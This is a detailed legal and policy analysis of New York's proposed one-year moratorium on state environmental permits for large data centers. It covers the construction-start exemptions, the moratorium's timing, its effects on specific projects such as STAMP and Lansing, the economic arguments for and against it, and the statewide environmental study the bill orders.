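The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's stormwater permit defines the start of construction as the first disturbance of soil for clearing, grading or excavation. Demolition and installing erosion controls can count too. Under federal air rules, the owner must first have all the permits needed before construction, but can then count as having started by signing a binding construction contract, even with no work on site. New York courts require more before they let an owner finish a project despite a new zoning restriction. Under the "vested rights" rule, which the state's highest court applied in *Town of Orangetown v.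 Magee* (1996), the owner must have done substantial work and spent substantial money under a valid permit.

One hypothetical project has lawfully cleared its site but still needs an air permit for a later phase. Another has all its preconstruction permits and a binding contract with a builder but has done no work on the site.

| Test | Cleared site, air permit missing | Permits and contract, no site work |
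|---|---|---|
| DEC stormwater permit | Started | Not started |
| Federal air rules | Not started | Started |
| Vested rights | Probably not enough | Probably not enough |

The stormwater definition seems the best fit. It comes from DEC, the agency that would apply the moratorium, and is closest to the ordinary meaning of starting construction. The federal air test fits badly because the exemption is most useful to projects that still need approvals. The vested rights test protects owners when a law has no exemption for them, but this bill has one. The bill also does not mention substantial work or spending.

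But DEC's definition is not binding here, because the stormwater permit states that its definitions apply only to that permit. A court might require more than a few hours of bulldozing, and it would be unlikely to rule in favor of a developer who dug without the required letter.

If breaking ground is enough, developers would have a reason to start before the governor acts on the bill. The stormwater rules limit who could do so, because a builder must normally have the project's other major DEC permits, or a notice from DEC that it can proceed without them, before using the general stormwater permit. Most projects that could lawfully start in time would therefore already have their main approvals.

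The exemption would still help projects that started before the effective date with approvals that come later. A builder who wants to disturb more than five acres of soil at once needs another authorization letter, which comes from DEC unless the local government reviews stormwater plans. A project that had started on four acres before the effective date could still get that letter from DEC. A project that had its permits but started a week after that date could not, and would have to limit the soil it disturbs to five acres at a time.

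### Testing an expansion

Suppose a 30 MW data center opened in 2020 and its owner wants to add 25 MW. The owner plans a new building on six acres of the same site, with more generators and fuel tanks.

The first exemption would cover part of the project. The center already has an air permit and a fuel registration, so the owner could file the generators and tanks as modifications to them. DEC might classify the air permit change as material, which would raise the dispute over new applications.

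The new building itself is harder to fit under that exemption. Stormwater coverage for the original construction normally ends once the builder has finished the work and stabilized the soil, so the new building would need a new letter. If the original work were still under way, the owner could update the existing notice and receive a revised letter, which looks much more like a modification. An expansion inside the existing building would avoid the problem.

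The second exemption might cover every later expansion on an exempt site. It applies to "large data centers" that started construction before the effective date, not to particular buildings or phases, and the bill treats commonly owned facilities on one site as a single data center. On a literal reading, the moratorium would never apply to a data center that started construction years ago, however much it grew. Under the same reading, a developer could start the first building of a ten-building campus before the effective date and get permits for the other nine during the moratorium.

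DEC could object that the expansion is a separate project with its own start date. The bill's community program gives that view some support, because it treats major expansions separately from new centers. But the moratorium doesn't mention expansions, so the owner seems to have the better argument on the wording. DEC has the better argument on the bill's purpose, since 25 MW of new demand has much the same effects whether or not there is an older data center beside it.

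The owner of a 15 MW center that started construction before the effective date could not rely as easily on the second exemption to expand it to 40 MW, because it did not start as a large data center. Modifications of the center's existing permits would still fall under the first exemption.

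## When the moratorium would start and end

The moratorium would start on the day the bill becomes law and end one year later. As of 2 December 2026, the bill had not become law.

Section 12 makes the whole act take effect immediately, and section 31-0103 bars DEC approvals "prior to one year after the effective date". If Hochul signs on 15 December 2026, the moratorium starts that day and ends on 15 December 2027. The literal wording bars approvals only before the anniversary, so DEC could issue them on 15 December 2027 itself.

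### The start date

According to Best Law Firms and Barclay Damon's alert *New York Establishes First-in-the-Nation Statewide Moratorium on Data Center Permits* (2026), the moratorium takes effect as soon as the governor signs the bill. The one-year period would run the same way if the bill became law without a signature or through a veto override.

The moratorium's start and end dates depend on when Hochul signs the bill, not on the Legislature's vote on 4 June. If she had signed it on 5 June, the moratorium would have ended on 5 June 2027. Signing on 15 December moves both dates back by just over six months.

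Delay therefore does not shorten the moratorium, but it gives developers more time to get DEC approvals or start construction before it begins. Projects between 20 and 50 MW benefit most from the extra time, because Executive Order 62 does not cover them. Maine's moratorium bill, which its governor vetoed in April, had a fixed end date of November 2027, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a public policy research center in Albany. Each month of delay in signing that bill would have shortened the moratorium by a month.

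Some lawmakers wanted New York's moratorium to start quickly. State Senator Jeremy Zellner called on Hochul to sign the bill the day after it passed, according to BTPM's *Lawmakers urge Hochul to sign one-year data center moratorium* (2026). But Hughes reported in September that Hochul often leaves larger or more controversial bills until late in the year. Over the summer, Hochul said of her review of bills in general that "we've got some time".

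The latest possible start is probably about 30 January 2027, if the bill reaches Hochul at the very end of December and she takes the full thirty days allowed after a final adjournment. She used this period in January 2023 to veto a bill on wrongful-death lawsuits that the previous Legislature had passed in June 2022. If she signed the moratorium bill on 30 January 2027, the moratorium would last until 30 January 2028.

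The June bill has no grace period, whereas the Senate's February moratorium bill would have taken effect thirty days after becoming law. The February bill also expressly covered pending applications. The June bill does not mention them, but it would stop them too, because it bars DEC from issuing approvals regardless of when the developer applied. A developer still waiting for approval on the day of signing would have to wait another year, unless an exemption applied.

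### The end date

The bill gives neither DEC nor the governor the power to extend the moratorium or end it early. If DEC finished its statewide study after nine months, developers would still have to wait the other three. If DEC finished the study late or not at all, approvals could still resume after one year.

The Legislature could pass a new law to extend the moratorium. Its regular session usually runs from January to early June, so the 2027 session would be the last regular chance to extend a moratorium ending in December 2027. Lawmakers might have to decide before seeing even a draft of the study.

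The February bill's moratorium would have ended 90 days after DEC issued new environmental regulations and the PSC took its required actions on rates. DEC could not issue the regulations until three years after the effective date, so the moratorium would have lasted at least three years and three months. It had no maximum length and would have continued indefinitely if either agency had failed to act.

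The June bill gives developers a date they can plan around, but the state is no longer assured that new rules will be ready when approvals resume. By contrast, a Minnesota proposal listed by the Rockefeller Institute would block permits until the state's utility regulator submits a report, and until July 2027 at the earliest. Accounts differ on how long Hochul's order lasts. Davis Polk (2026) reports in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* that it lasts until a final impact statement is complete, while Randolph (2026) reports in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that it lasts up to a year.

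### How the hearing rule could lengthen the wait

The bill's separate rule on public hearings would extend the wait beyond a year for some projects. DEC could not approve a large data center unless the developer had held a hearing in a host community at least three months earlier, after giving residents at least 30 days' notice.

To get an approval on 15 December 2027, a developer would need to announce the hearing by 16 August and hold it by 15 September. A developer who waited for the moratorium to end before announcing a hearing could not get an approval until about 14 April 2028.

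Developers might not be able to hold a valid hearing early in the year. The PSC and DEC can set requirements for the hearings, but the bill gives them no deadline. A cautious developer might wait for those requirements rather than risk having to repeat the hearing. Gonzalez expected negotiations with the governor's office to produce clearer guidelines on hearings, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

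The hearing rule could also delay projects that are exempt from the moratorium. The two exemptions, for changes to existing permits and for projects that have started construction, apply only to section 31-0103. The hearing rule is in section 31-0105, which has no exemptions and would take effect on the same day. If Hochul signs on 15 December 2026, a developer who is already building but still needs a DEC approval might have to wait until mid-April 2027 for it, even if they announced a hearing immediately.

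That reading is less convincing for an operating data center that only needs to renew a permit. The bill requires the hearing to be held where the "proposed" center "is to be constructed", which suggests that the drafters had new projects in mind.

### The full timetable

Some of the bill's deadlines run from the effective date, while others are fixed calendar dates. The last column is based on the assumption that the bill becomes law on 15 December 2026.

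| Time set in the bill | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Moratorium starts; hearing and construction labor rules apply | 15 December 2026 |
| Within 90 days | PSC opens a proceeding on community benefits | 15 March 2027 |
| After one year | Moratorium ends | 15 December 2027 |
| Within one year | State agencies set energy efficiency goals | 15 December 2027 |
| Within 18 months | DEC issues the final environmental impact report | 15 June 2028 |
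| By 1 June 2030 | Utilities have separate rates for large data centers fully in place | 1 June 2030 |
| From 2030 | Data centers of 5 MW or more get at least one-third of their electricity from renewable sources | 2030 to 2034 |
| From 2035 | The renewable share rises to at least two-thirds | 2035 to 2039 |
| From 2040 | The renewable share rises to at least 90 percent | 2040 onward |

The dates from 2030 onward would stay the same no matter how late the bill became law. Utilities would have had almost four years to put the new rates in place if Hochul had signed the bill in June 2026, but they will have less than three and a half years if she signs it in mid-December.

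The 90-day deadline applies only to opening the community benefits proceeding. The bill sets no deadline for finishing it, so the program might not exist when the moratorium ends. Some utilities would have to propose separate rates for large data centers well before the 2030 deadline because, once the bill is law, the PSC could not approve a utility's new request to change its rates unless the request included them.

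The efficiency goals have their own compliance periods. A data center operating before the effective date would have two years to comply, and one that opened in the following year would have one year. The bill does not make clear when these periods begin. If they ran from the effective date, a newly opened center might have to comply on the day the goals were due. It makes more sense to count from the day the agencies adopt the goals. If the agencies adopted them on 15 December 2027, the newer centers would have until December 2028 and the older ones until December 2029.

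The bill sets no date for one renewable energy rule, which would require data centers of 5 MW or more to generate as much of their energy as feasible from renewable sources on site. Since the act takes effect immediately, this requirement would presumably begin at once, although the PSC would first have to decide what kind of independent verification to accept.

### Approvals could resume before the study is finished

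The moratorium would last 12 months, but DEC would have 18 months to complete its study. If the governor signed the bill on 15 December 2026, DEC could approve large data centers in the six months before the final report was due.

DEC could publish even the draft report after approvals resumed. It must accept public comments on the draft for at least 120 days before issuing the final report. It could therefore post the draft as late as about 16 February 2028, two months after the moratorium ended, and still meet the June 2028 deadline.

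DEC would need to post the draft by about 17 August 2027 for the final report to be ready when the moratorium ends. It would then have eight months to write the draft instead of fourteen, and no time to revise the report after the comment period closed.

Supporters have described the moratorium as time for study without addressing the possibility that it could end before the studies are finished. Alliance for Green Economy's *New York Lawmakers Pass Sweeping Data Center Moratorium*, a press release from an environmental group, states that the moratorium "buys time for crucial studies" and that the state will study data centers while it lasts. DEC would probably begin the work during that year, but the bill does not require it to finish before the moratorium ends. BTPM reports that supporters expect time to study environmental effects before the state approves permits, but the bill does not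 guarantee that either.

Other descriptions of the bill are unclear or wrong about the deadline for the final report. NYPIRG (2026), a student-directed advocacy group that supports the pause, describes the bill as requiring the "commencement" of a review, but the bill also sets a date for the final report. The Rockefeller Institute gives that date as "no sooner than 18 months" after the bill becomes law, which is the wording of the February bill. The June bill has "no later than". Under the Rockefeller Institute's version, the report could not be ready before the moratorium ended, whereas the June bill allows DEC to finish it early.

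Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported both the one-year pause and the year-and-a-half deadline but did not comment on the difference. In public, opponents have mainly objected to having a pause at all. Smythe Anderson of the Digital Power Network, a coalition of bitcoin miners and digital infrastructure companies, told King (2026), in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, that existing permit reviews protect the public and that a moratorium would signal that New York was not open for business.

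Critics on both sides could object to the gap, though they do not appear to have done so publicly. Environmental groups could argue that DEC would be approving projects without the evidence the pause was meant to provide. Developers could ask why they had to wait a year if the state was willing to approve projects without the study.

### How much the gap matters

The best answer to both criticisms is that the study is only one part of the bill. The Alliance for a Green Economy comes close to this point when it argues that the rest of the bill "puts that time to use". A data center that DEC approved in January 2028 would already have gone through a local hearing, and its builders would have to follow the labor rules. The separate utility rates and renewable energy requirements would also apply to it as each took effect.

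Those rules would not replace the study, however, because they deal mainly with costs, energy and benefits for local communities. DEC's report is supposed to recommend further laws and regulations on pollution and water use, and these could come too late to affect the design of a project that already had its permits.

The recommendations for new laws could take especially long to have an effect. A final report in mid-June 2028 would probably come out just after the Legislature's regular session ended. Lawmakers could work from the draft if DEC posted it by February, but otherwise they might not take up the recommendations until January 2029, more than a year after approvals resumed.

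Supporters could also reply that DEC may finish early. It would have some help, because Executive Order 62 directs the Department of Public Service to prepare a similar study of data centers' environmental effects. But in eight months DEC would have to report on data centers across the state, including the noise from each one at regular distances up to half a mile away, and hold hearings in at least five regions. DEC's statewide study of high-volume hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting natural gas, took from 2008 to 2015. The law set no comparable deadline for that study, so it is a weak guide to how long this one would take, but it is a reason not to count on an early finish.

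The bill does not penalize DEC for missing the 18-month deadline. Someone with a sufficient stake could ask a court to order DEC to issue the report, but a court order would not bring the moratorium back.

DEC would also have limited power to hold applications until the study was ready. Its ordinary permit deadlines would still apply, and an unfinished statewide report would be a weak reason to deny a project that met the existing rules. DEC could use what it had learned so far when reviewing a project's effects.

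Developers might get only a few projects approved during the gap, because an approval in those six months would require a complete application, a timely hearing and usually a finished environmental review. But the projects that were ready could include the largest ones.

A chapter amendment could close the gap by extending the moratorium to 18 months or by requiring the final report within a year. The second option would avoid a longer pause but might produce a worse study. Hochul's staff told Axios in July that the bill raised complicated policy questions and needed more negotiation, though the only example in the Axios article was the rules for public hearings.

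## What the moratorium would mean for projects already proposed

If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the moratorium would delay two of New York's best-known data center proposals, at the STAMP industrial park in Genesee County and in Lansing, in Tompkins County. It would probably change little for a larger proposal in East Fishkill, whose developer has so far asked only for a grid study. It would probably not stop work at Lake Mariner in Niagara County, where the developer is already building.

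All four are far above 20 MW, so it makes no difference to them how DEC measures peak demand.

| Project | Size | DEC approvals still needed | Construction | Likely effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 500 MW | Stormwater letter, probably an air permit and fuel registration | Not begun | Stopped until December 2027 |
| Lansing | Up to about 300 MW | Stormwater letter, probably fuel registration, perhaps a wetlands permit | Not begun | Stopped, though local review could take up much of the year |
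| East Fishkill | 1,000 MW | All of them | Not begun | Stopped, but a longer town freeze already applies |
| Lake Mariner | 168 MW (newest building) | Few, if any, for that building | Well under way | Work continues |

### STAMP

The Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) covers about 1,250 acres in the town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500 MW, 2.2-million-square-foot complex there. The project was still a proposal on 4 December, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*. Contrary to that title, the bill has no exception for STAMP.

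A 500 MW complex needs DEC's stormwater letter before anyone can clear the ground. It would also need an air permit if it relied on diesel for backup. Generators covering the full load and running at the federal emission limit for large emergency engines could emit more than 1,700 tons of pollutants in 500 hours, mostly nitrogen oxides. The threshold for a major source is 100 tons.

DEC had not yet accepted Stream's applications as complete in mid-July, according to *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026), a press release by opponents, Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. Even if DEC has accepted them since, it could not issue the permits under the bill. Hochul's executive order may already be holding up the applications. A member of the governor's staff expected the order to affect projects that still need discretionary DEC permits, according to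 Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

Stream hoped to start construction in 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Proposed $19.4B NY data center faces infrastructure, community hurdles* (2026). In July it was still buying land at the park from Plug Power, a hydrogen company. *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) gives a final deadline of March for closing the $142 million sale. If the moratorium began in December, Stream would have to decide whether to complete the purchase while DEC could not approve the project.

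Stream could try to use the exemption for large data centers that have already started construction, since other companies have been building at STAMP for years. Plug Power began a hydrogen plant there, and a factory became the park's first operating tenant in October (Fanelli, 2026, *Edwards Vacuum opens $319 million plant at Genesee County's STAMP*). Neither is a data center, so their construction should not count. It is less clear whether work on a substation meant to power Stream's buildings would count, because the bill does not specify who must have done the work.

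### Lansing

TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now also builds AI data centers, wants to redevelop a former coal plant beside Cayuga Lake. The planned size has changed several times. *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus* (2025) describes a first phase of 138 MW, to be built between 2026 and 2028, and an eventual total of 400 MW. The plan is now for up to about 300 MW in one building, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026), a staff report on Fingerlakes1.com.

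Construction has not begun, and the project still faces environmental review. TeraWulf aims to submit updated plans and technical studies in February.

The stormwater letter is the clearest DEC approval the project would need. Opponents expect TeraWulf to clear more than 40 acres of forest, according to readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), a press release from the local group FLX Strong. The release describes three buildings, so its figure may predate the current design, but even a much smaller site would exceed the one-acre threshold.

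It is less clear whether the project would need air and water permits. According to the same release, TeraWulf told the town in April that it planned six diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. If they ran for 500 hours a year and emitted at the federal limit, they would produce about 53 tons of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons. That is below the major-source threshold, so the project might not need an air permit under the state's exemption for emergency generators. TeraWulf would still have to register its fuel tanks if they held more than about an hour's supply at full load. The company now plans a closed cooling system that would not routinely use lake water.

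FLX Strong also expects a new power line to be built through wetlands, although TeraWulf's *Our Sites* promotes the location partly for its existing transmission capacity. If a line is needed and the local utility applies for the wetlands permit, the moratorium might not cover that permit, because DEC would issue it to the utility.

The moratorium might delay this project by much less than a year, because the town could review TeraWulf's February plans while DEC's approvals were on hold. If that review lasted until September 2027, a moratorium ending in mid-December would add about three months. Because developers could keep working on designs, studies and local approvals, the bill would have less effect than a local official predicted in June when discussing a different proposal, at a former coke plant in Tonawanda. The official said a state moratorium would mean the developer "can't do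 anything for a year", according to Audacy's *Data center plans for Tonawanda Coke site on hold*.

The town may stop the project first. On 18 November its board voted 3 to 2 to ban data centers, but landowners had filed a written protest. When owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land object, state law can require a three-fourths majority, which is four votes on a five-member board. The ban would therefore fail if the protest is valid. TeraWulf is also suing over the town's handling of records requests and alleged violations of the open meetings law (*TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026)).

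### East Fishkill

The largest of the four proposals, a 1,000 MW data center in East Fishkill, Dutchess County, is also the least developed. Treetop Development, a New Jersey company, has asked NYISO to study the project. It had spent two years seeking approval for two warehouses on the same land. When a reporter asked about the data center, Treetop's director of development said the company was "still pursuing the warehouse project", according to Development Docket's *Daily Brief* (2026), which summarizes the Poughkeepsie Journal.

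By late June Treetop had not filed a site plan or formal application for a data center with the town. The town supervisor told Nandy (2026, *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers*) that local zoning did not allow standalone data centers anyway. The town board then unanimously adopted its three-year freeze (Guerra, 2026, *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze*). The freeze should last until about June 2029, a year and a half longer than a state moratorium that began in December. The state bill would therefore add a second legal obstacle but would not lengthen Treetop's wait.

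It is also unclear whether Treetop's project meets the bill's utility test yet, because Treetop made its request to NYISO, which does not supply customers. According to Infrasure's *1 Gig Data Center East Fishkill, NY (NYISO-1738)* (2026), a profile based on grid records, the project would connect to Con Edison's network. If Con Edison has spent money studying the connection, the project probably meets the test.

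The answer could matter if Treetop got DEC's permission to clear the land for warehouses and later decided to use it for computing. Treetop would still need the town's permission and any other DEC approvals.

### Lake Mariner

The bill's construction exemption would cover projects such as the 168 MW building at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus under any sensible definition of construction. The company placed the building's last structural beam in March 2026 and expected to switch on the power between July and September (Oladimeji, 2026, *TeraWulf Completes Latest Data Center at New York's Lake Mariner Campus*).

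TeraWulf plans six buildings in total, and on a literal reading the exemption might cover all six, including any it has not started. For a company with several hundred megawatts still to build, the dispute over expansions would matter more than the 20 MW threshold.

### The queue is much larger than what will be built

Large electricity users have asked to connect far more demand than New York is likely to see. In 2022, NYISO's queue had six large projects totaling 1,045 MW. By July 2025 it had 29, totaling nearly 6,055 MW, according to NYISO. At the end of that year it had 48, totaling about 12,000 MW.

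The queue also includes chip factories and other manufacturing plants, which the moratorium would not affect. The 28 data centers in the Senate's press release total 9,682 MW, which would be about four-fifths of the queue's 12,000 MW if both figures date from around the same time. The other 20 projects would then average about 116 MW each, about a third of the data centers' average.

Some entries in *New York Data Center Records*, a list compiled by the tracking site Interconnection.fyi, are hard to classify. One is called "580 STAMP load increase", which suggests that the request covers the whole industrial park and that only part of the added load would be for Stream.

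A developer can hold a place in the queue without having land, permits, money or a customer. Companies often request studies of several sites to find out where they can get power, then drop the ones that need expensive new lines. A developer may also lose a customer to another state or fail to win local approval. The East Fishkill project alone accounts for about a tenth of the data center total, and its developer says it is still pursuing warehouses.

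NYISO expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of the demand in the July 2025 queue to be on the system by 2035, or about 41 to 66 percent of what companies had requested. The share could be lower for the longer queue at the end of 2025, because the newest projects have had the least time to secure land and customers. NYISO has been revising how it handles large connection requests and planned to send new rules to federal regulators in December 2026, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*.

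The moratorium would delay far less than 9,682 MW of construction, because many of the projects would not have been ready to build in 2027 and some would never have gone ahead.

### The economic objections

The Business Council objects to the whole bill. Its vice president, Ken Pokalsky, wrote that the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would significantly harm economic development, Inside Climate News reported. Most of those mandates would remain after the moratorium ended, so shortening it would not satisfy the group.

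Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed only the moratorium. He told Inside Climate News that it would take away construction jobs the union wants, and that its members had been training for years to build and maintain data centers.

That concern is strongest for projects that could otherwise start in 2027, such as STAMP. A pipefitter who is out of work that year gains little from a job that starts in 2028. But the moratorium would not reduce work on the exempt buildings at Lake Mariner, and East Fishkill has no construction jobs to lose yet. For projects that go ahead later, the moratorium would delay most of the work rather than eliminate it.

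New York would lose the jobs if developers built elsewhere. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that a moratorium would discourage investment and signal that the state is "closed for business". TeraWulf is also planning a campus in eastern Kentucky. The first 500 MW there is due in the second half of 2028, and none of the planned computing capacity is under contract yet, so a customer that could not wait for Lansing might go there instead. TeraWulf is pursuing both sites, so the Kentucky project does not show that the bill has driven investment away.

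Genesee County estimates that it could lose nearly $500 million in revenue over 30 years, an average of about $17 million a year. It would lose that much only if it lost the STAMP project altogether. If Stream built the same project a year late, the county would receive most of the money a year later.

The estimate also depends on Stream building the full project if there were no moratorium and making the expected payments for decades. Stream has already changed its plans, with a second proposal 60 percent larger than its first, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026). State tax policy may also change, since Hochul plans to seek legislation in 2027 on tax incentives for the largest data centers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

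The loss would be that large only if no other taxpayer used the land and electricity. *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (Investigative Post, 2025) reports that Stream would leave only about 93 MW for the park's other tenants. Without Stream, the park could offer nearly 600 MW to manufacturers. But the county's development agency turned to data centers partly because it needed help finishing a substation and recovering grant money, so finding replacements might take years.

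Stream's requested tax breaks are much larger than the county's estimate. *Update on STAMP Data Center* (Ciurczak, 2026), a Sierra Club article, reports that the company asked for $801 million in February and that the project would create 125 permanent jobs. NY Renews' *Public comments on STREAM US Data Centers STAMP data center complex* reports a later request for $1.46 billion. If the number of jobs has not changed, that is nearly $12 million per job.

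The $1.46 billion tax break request weakens the case for treating the project mainly as a source of public revenue. Although the request exceeds the $500 million, this does not show that the county would lose money, because some of the taxes would otherwise go to the state or other local bodies, and a tax break costs the public nothing if the project would not have come without it.

### The supporters' reply

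Gonzalez argues that data centers create few jobs for the money spent on them. Inside Climate News cited a New York Focus report that a $77 million subsidy for one data center had led to a single permanent job. That is an extreme case, but the 125 permanent jobs STAMP would create are still few for a project costing $19.4 billion. Gonzalez also expects grid improvements to create construction jobs, though the bill does not guarantee that these would arrive during the moratorium or go to the same workers.

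Evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and all or part of 11 other states, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of a 2024 auction for power plant capacity to data center demand. Customers ultimately pay most of that cost. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. New customers can lower prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales.

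New customers are more likely to lower bills when the grid has spare capacity, and New York's spare capacity is shrinking. FLX Strong quotes NYISO's warning that the "margin for error is extremely narrow" and that most plausible futures include significant reliability shortfalls within ten years. NYISO also emphasized power plant retirements, so data centers are only part of the problem. Still, it expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of demand from large users by 2035, which equals 7 to 12 percent of the state's record demand.

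A one-year moratorium would do little about electricity bills by itself, because it would delay new demand without adding power plants or changing who pays for them. The supporters' argument about electricity bills therefore depends mostly on the legislation's lasting rules.

The moratorium would do more to help local governments that are struggling to assess projects. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit opposed to the Lansing project, argues that volunteer planning boards should not have to take on billionaires and their law firms. The changing plans for Lansing support her argument. FLX Strong says that TeraWulf promised in 2025 to use no diesel generators or lake water, then told the planning board in April 2026 that it wanted six generators and up to 700,000 gallons of lake water on hot days. By November the company had a new design with a different cooling system.

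Neighbors outside the town have even less influence. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory borders STAMP, and its members worry about stormwater running into their streams. The park's rules require a conservation buffer of 500 to 1,600 feet beside the Nation's land, according to the Town of Alabama's *Data Center Questions* (2026). But the Nation does not control the town's zoning or the county agency that runs the park. Investigative Post calculates that the agency could earn $76 million to $126 million in fees from the project. Members of the Nation, the Sierra Club and the legislature of neighboring Orleans County all wanted DEC to lead the environmental review instead.

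Shortly before the bill passed, Hochul favored leaving decisions on data centers to local governments, according to Inside Climate News. Towns can impose their own pauses, as East Fishkill and Oneonta have done, but others may want the investment. In September a town board voted 3 to 2 to clear the way for a 635 MW data center in Massena, near the St. Lawrence River, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). If that project still needs DEC approvals, the moratorium would delay it despite the town's vote.

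## The environmental study the bill orders

Section 31-0107 of the bill orders DEC to write an "environmental impact report" on data centers across New York within 18 months of the bill becoming law. The report would give local boards another source of information for judging data center proposals, which they now judge largely on developers' figures. It must also recommend new laws and regulations, but nobody would have to adopt the recommendations, and DEC's permits would not depend on them.

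DEC would have to consult DPS, NYISO, the Department of Health and the Environmental Facilities Corporation (a state body that finances water and sewer projects), but it would not need their agreement.

### What DEC would have to measure

The report would cover existing, proposed and expected data centers, starting at 1 MW.

| Subject | What the report must cover | Who probably has the figures |
|---|---|---|
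| Number and size | Number, location, acreage, and average and peak load; active proposals; future growth | Utilities, NYISO, property records |
| Electricity | Total use, how it is generated, and any discounts or subsidies | Utilities, NYISO, New York Power Authority |
| Water | Amounts withdrawn, evaporated and discharged; sources and temperatures; effects on public water systems | DEC permit files, local water systems, owners |
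| Land | Total acreage, effects on farmland, reuse of public sites | Property records and soil maps |
| Pollution | Greenhouse gases, air and water pollutants, and noise; health effects nearby | DEC permit files, owners, new measurements |
| Electronic waste | Volume by type, and how owners dispose of it | Owners and recyclers |
| Affected communities | Effects on disadvantaged communities and on Indigenous nations within ten miles | DEC's other findings, combined with maps |
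| Public money | Tax breaks and other public funds received | Local development agencies, tax authorities, owners |

DEC would also have to review the laws that already deal with data centers' environmental effects.

The New York State Senate print requires separate figures for each data center's greenhouse gases, air pollutants, water pollution and noise. It requires only statewide totals for electricity and electronic waste, though DEC would still need numbers or estimates from individual sites to calculate those totals.

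Measuring noise could take the most fieldwork. DEC must report the noise level at "regular intervals" from each center's property line out to half a mile, but the bill does not set the interval or the time of day. Readings every 500 feet in four directions would come to 24 per site, or more than 3,000 for the state's 132 data centers if all of them reach 1 MW. DEC would probably measure at some sites and use computer models for the rest, as it would have to for centers that have not been built.

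The greenhouse gas requirement has a more serious ambiguity. It covers gases "emitted by each existing data center", but most data centers emit little on site except when they run their generators. Most of the emissions come from the power plants that supply them, and a literal reading would leave those emissions out. An earlier bill on cryptocurrency mining (New York State Senate, 2021) avoided this problem by explicitly covering emissions from the mines' energy sources. DEC could still count power plant emissions under the new bill, because its list of topics is not exhaustive.

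The projections depend on how many proposed centers DEC expects developers to build. If it counted all 9,682 MW of data centers in the grid queue, its forecasts of water use and electronic waste could be almost four times as high as if it assumed 2,500 MW, the low end of NYISO's estimate for large users. The bill does not define an "active" proposal, so it is unclear whether the East Fishkill project, for which the developer has requested only a grid study, would count.

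DEC must examine effects on the four most productive groups of mineral soils in the state's farmland classification. It must also report whether data centers are reusing underused public property. The former coal plant in Lansing is privately owned, so the reporting requirement may not cover it, but reusing old industrial land, public or private, can spare farmland.

"Disadvantaged communities" is a term from the state's climate law for communities that a state working group identifies by criteria such as pollution, health and income. It is unclear whether the ten-mile limit applies to them or only to Indigenous nations. A circle with a ten-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, slightly more than New York City's land area, so DEC might have to consider much of the city for a single data center in Manhattan. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation is well within ten miles of STAMP.

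The list has little on the benefits of data centers. It includes the public money they receive but not the jobs they create or the taxes they pay. Assemblymember Barrett told The New Pine Plains Herald that the year would let the state understand the effects of data centers and "recognize what potential opportunities there are". DEC could add benefits to the report. Without them, lawmakers could not use it to judge whether a tax break was worth the cost.

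The list also omits effects on electricity bills, although it includes effects on water bills. NYPIRG describes the review as covering effects on ratepayers, which is broader than the bill's wording.

### Whether DEC could make companies provide data

Section 31-0107 does not require data center owners to give DEC any information, and it sets no penalty for refusing. DEC would have to rely on its existing powers and on what other agencies know.

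Those sources would provide a good deal of information. DPS oversees the utilities, which meter their customers' electricity. DEC's permit files show which generators a site may run and how much water it may withdraw. But actual use can be far below what a permit allows, and a data center on town water and sewers may have no DEC water permit.

Electronic waste is the hardest item to measure from outside. According to the findings in the February moratorium bill, owners replace AI hardware after two to five years. Some owners resell old servers and others send them to recyclers, and DEC might have no record of either.

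Several public bodies hold the records on subsidies. The bill directs DEC to consult the state's economic development agency and the Authorities Budget Office, which collects reports from local development agencies. It does not mention the tax department or the New York Power Authority, the state-owned company that sells discounted electricity to some businesses. DEC could ask both for help, but tax records on individual companies are generally confidential.

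Other parts of the bill would produce some data. Before a hearing on a proposed large data center, the developer would have to publish the center's projected energy and water use and any public incentives the developer has sought or received. The renewable energy rules would also require annual verification of electricity sources, but the required renewable shares would take effect too late to inform the report.

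DEC faced the same problem when it studied cryptocurrency mining under a 2022 law. Mines did not have to report their electricity demand, so DEC used public information on 11 operations and assumed they all ran at full capacity, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). From this, it estimated that they emitted three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

The same assumption would probably overstate the electricity use of ordinary data centers, since many have spare capacity. That gives owners whose real figures are lower a reason to share them. A chapter amendment requiring owners to report their electricity use, water use and waste to DEC would be more reliable.

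### Comments and hearings

DEC must post a draft of the report on its website and accept public comments for at least 120 days. It must also hold in-person hearings in at least five of nine regions: New York City, Long Island, the Hudson Valley together with the Capital Region, the North Country, the Mohawk Valley, the Finger Lakes, the Southern Tier, central New York and western New York.

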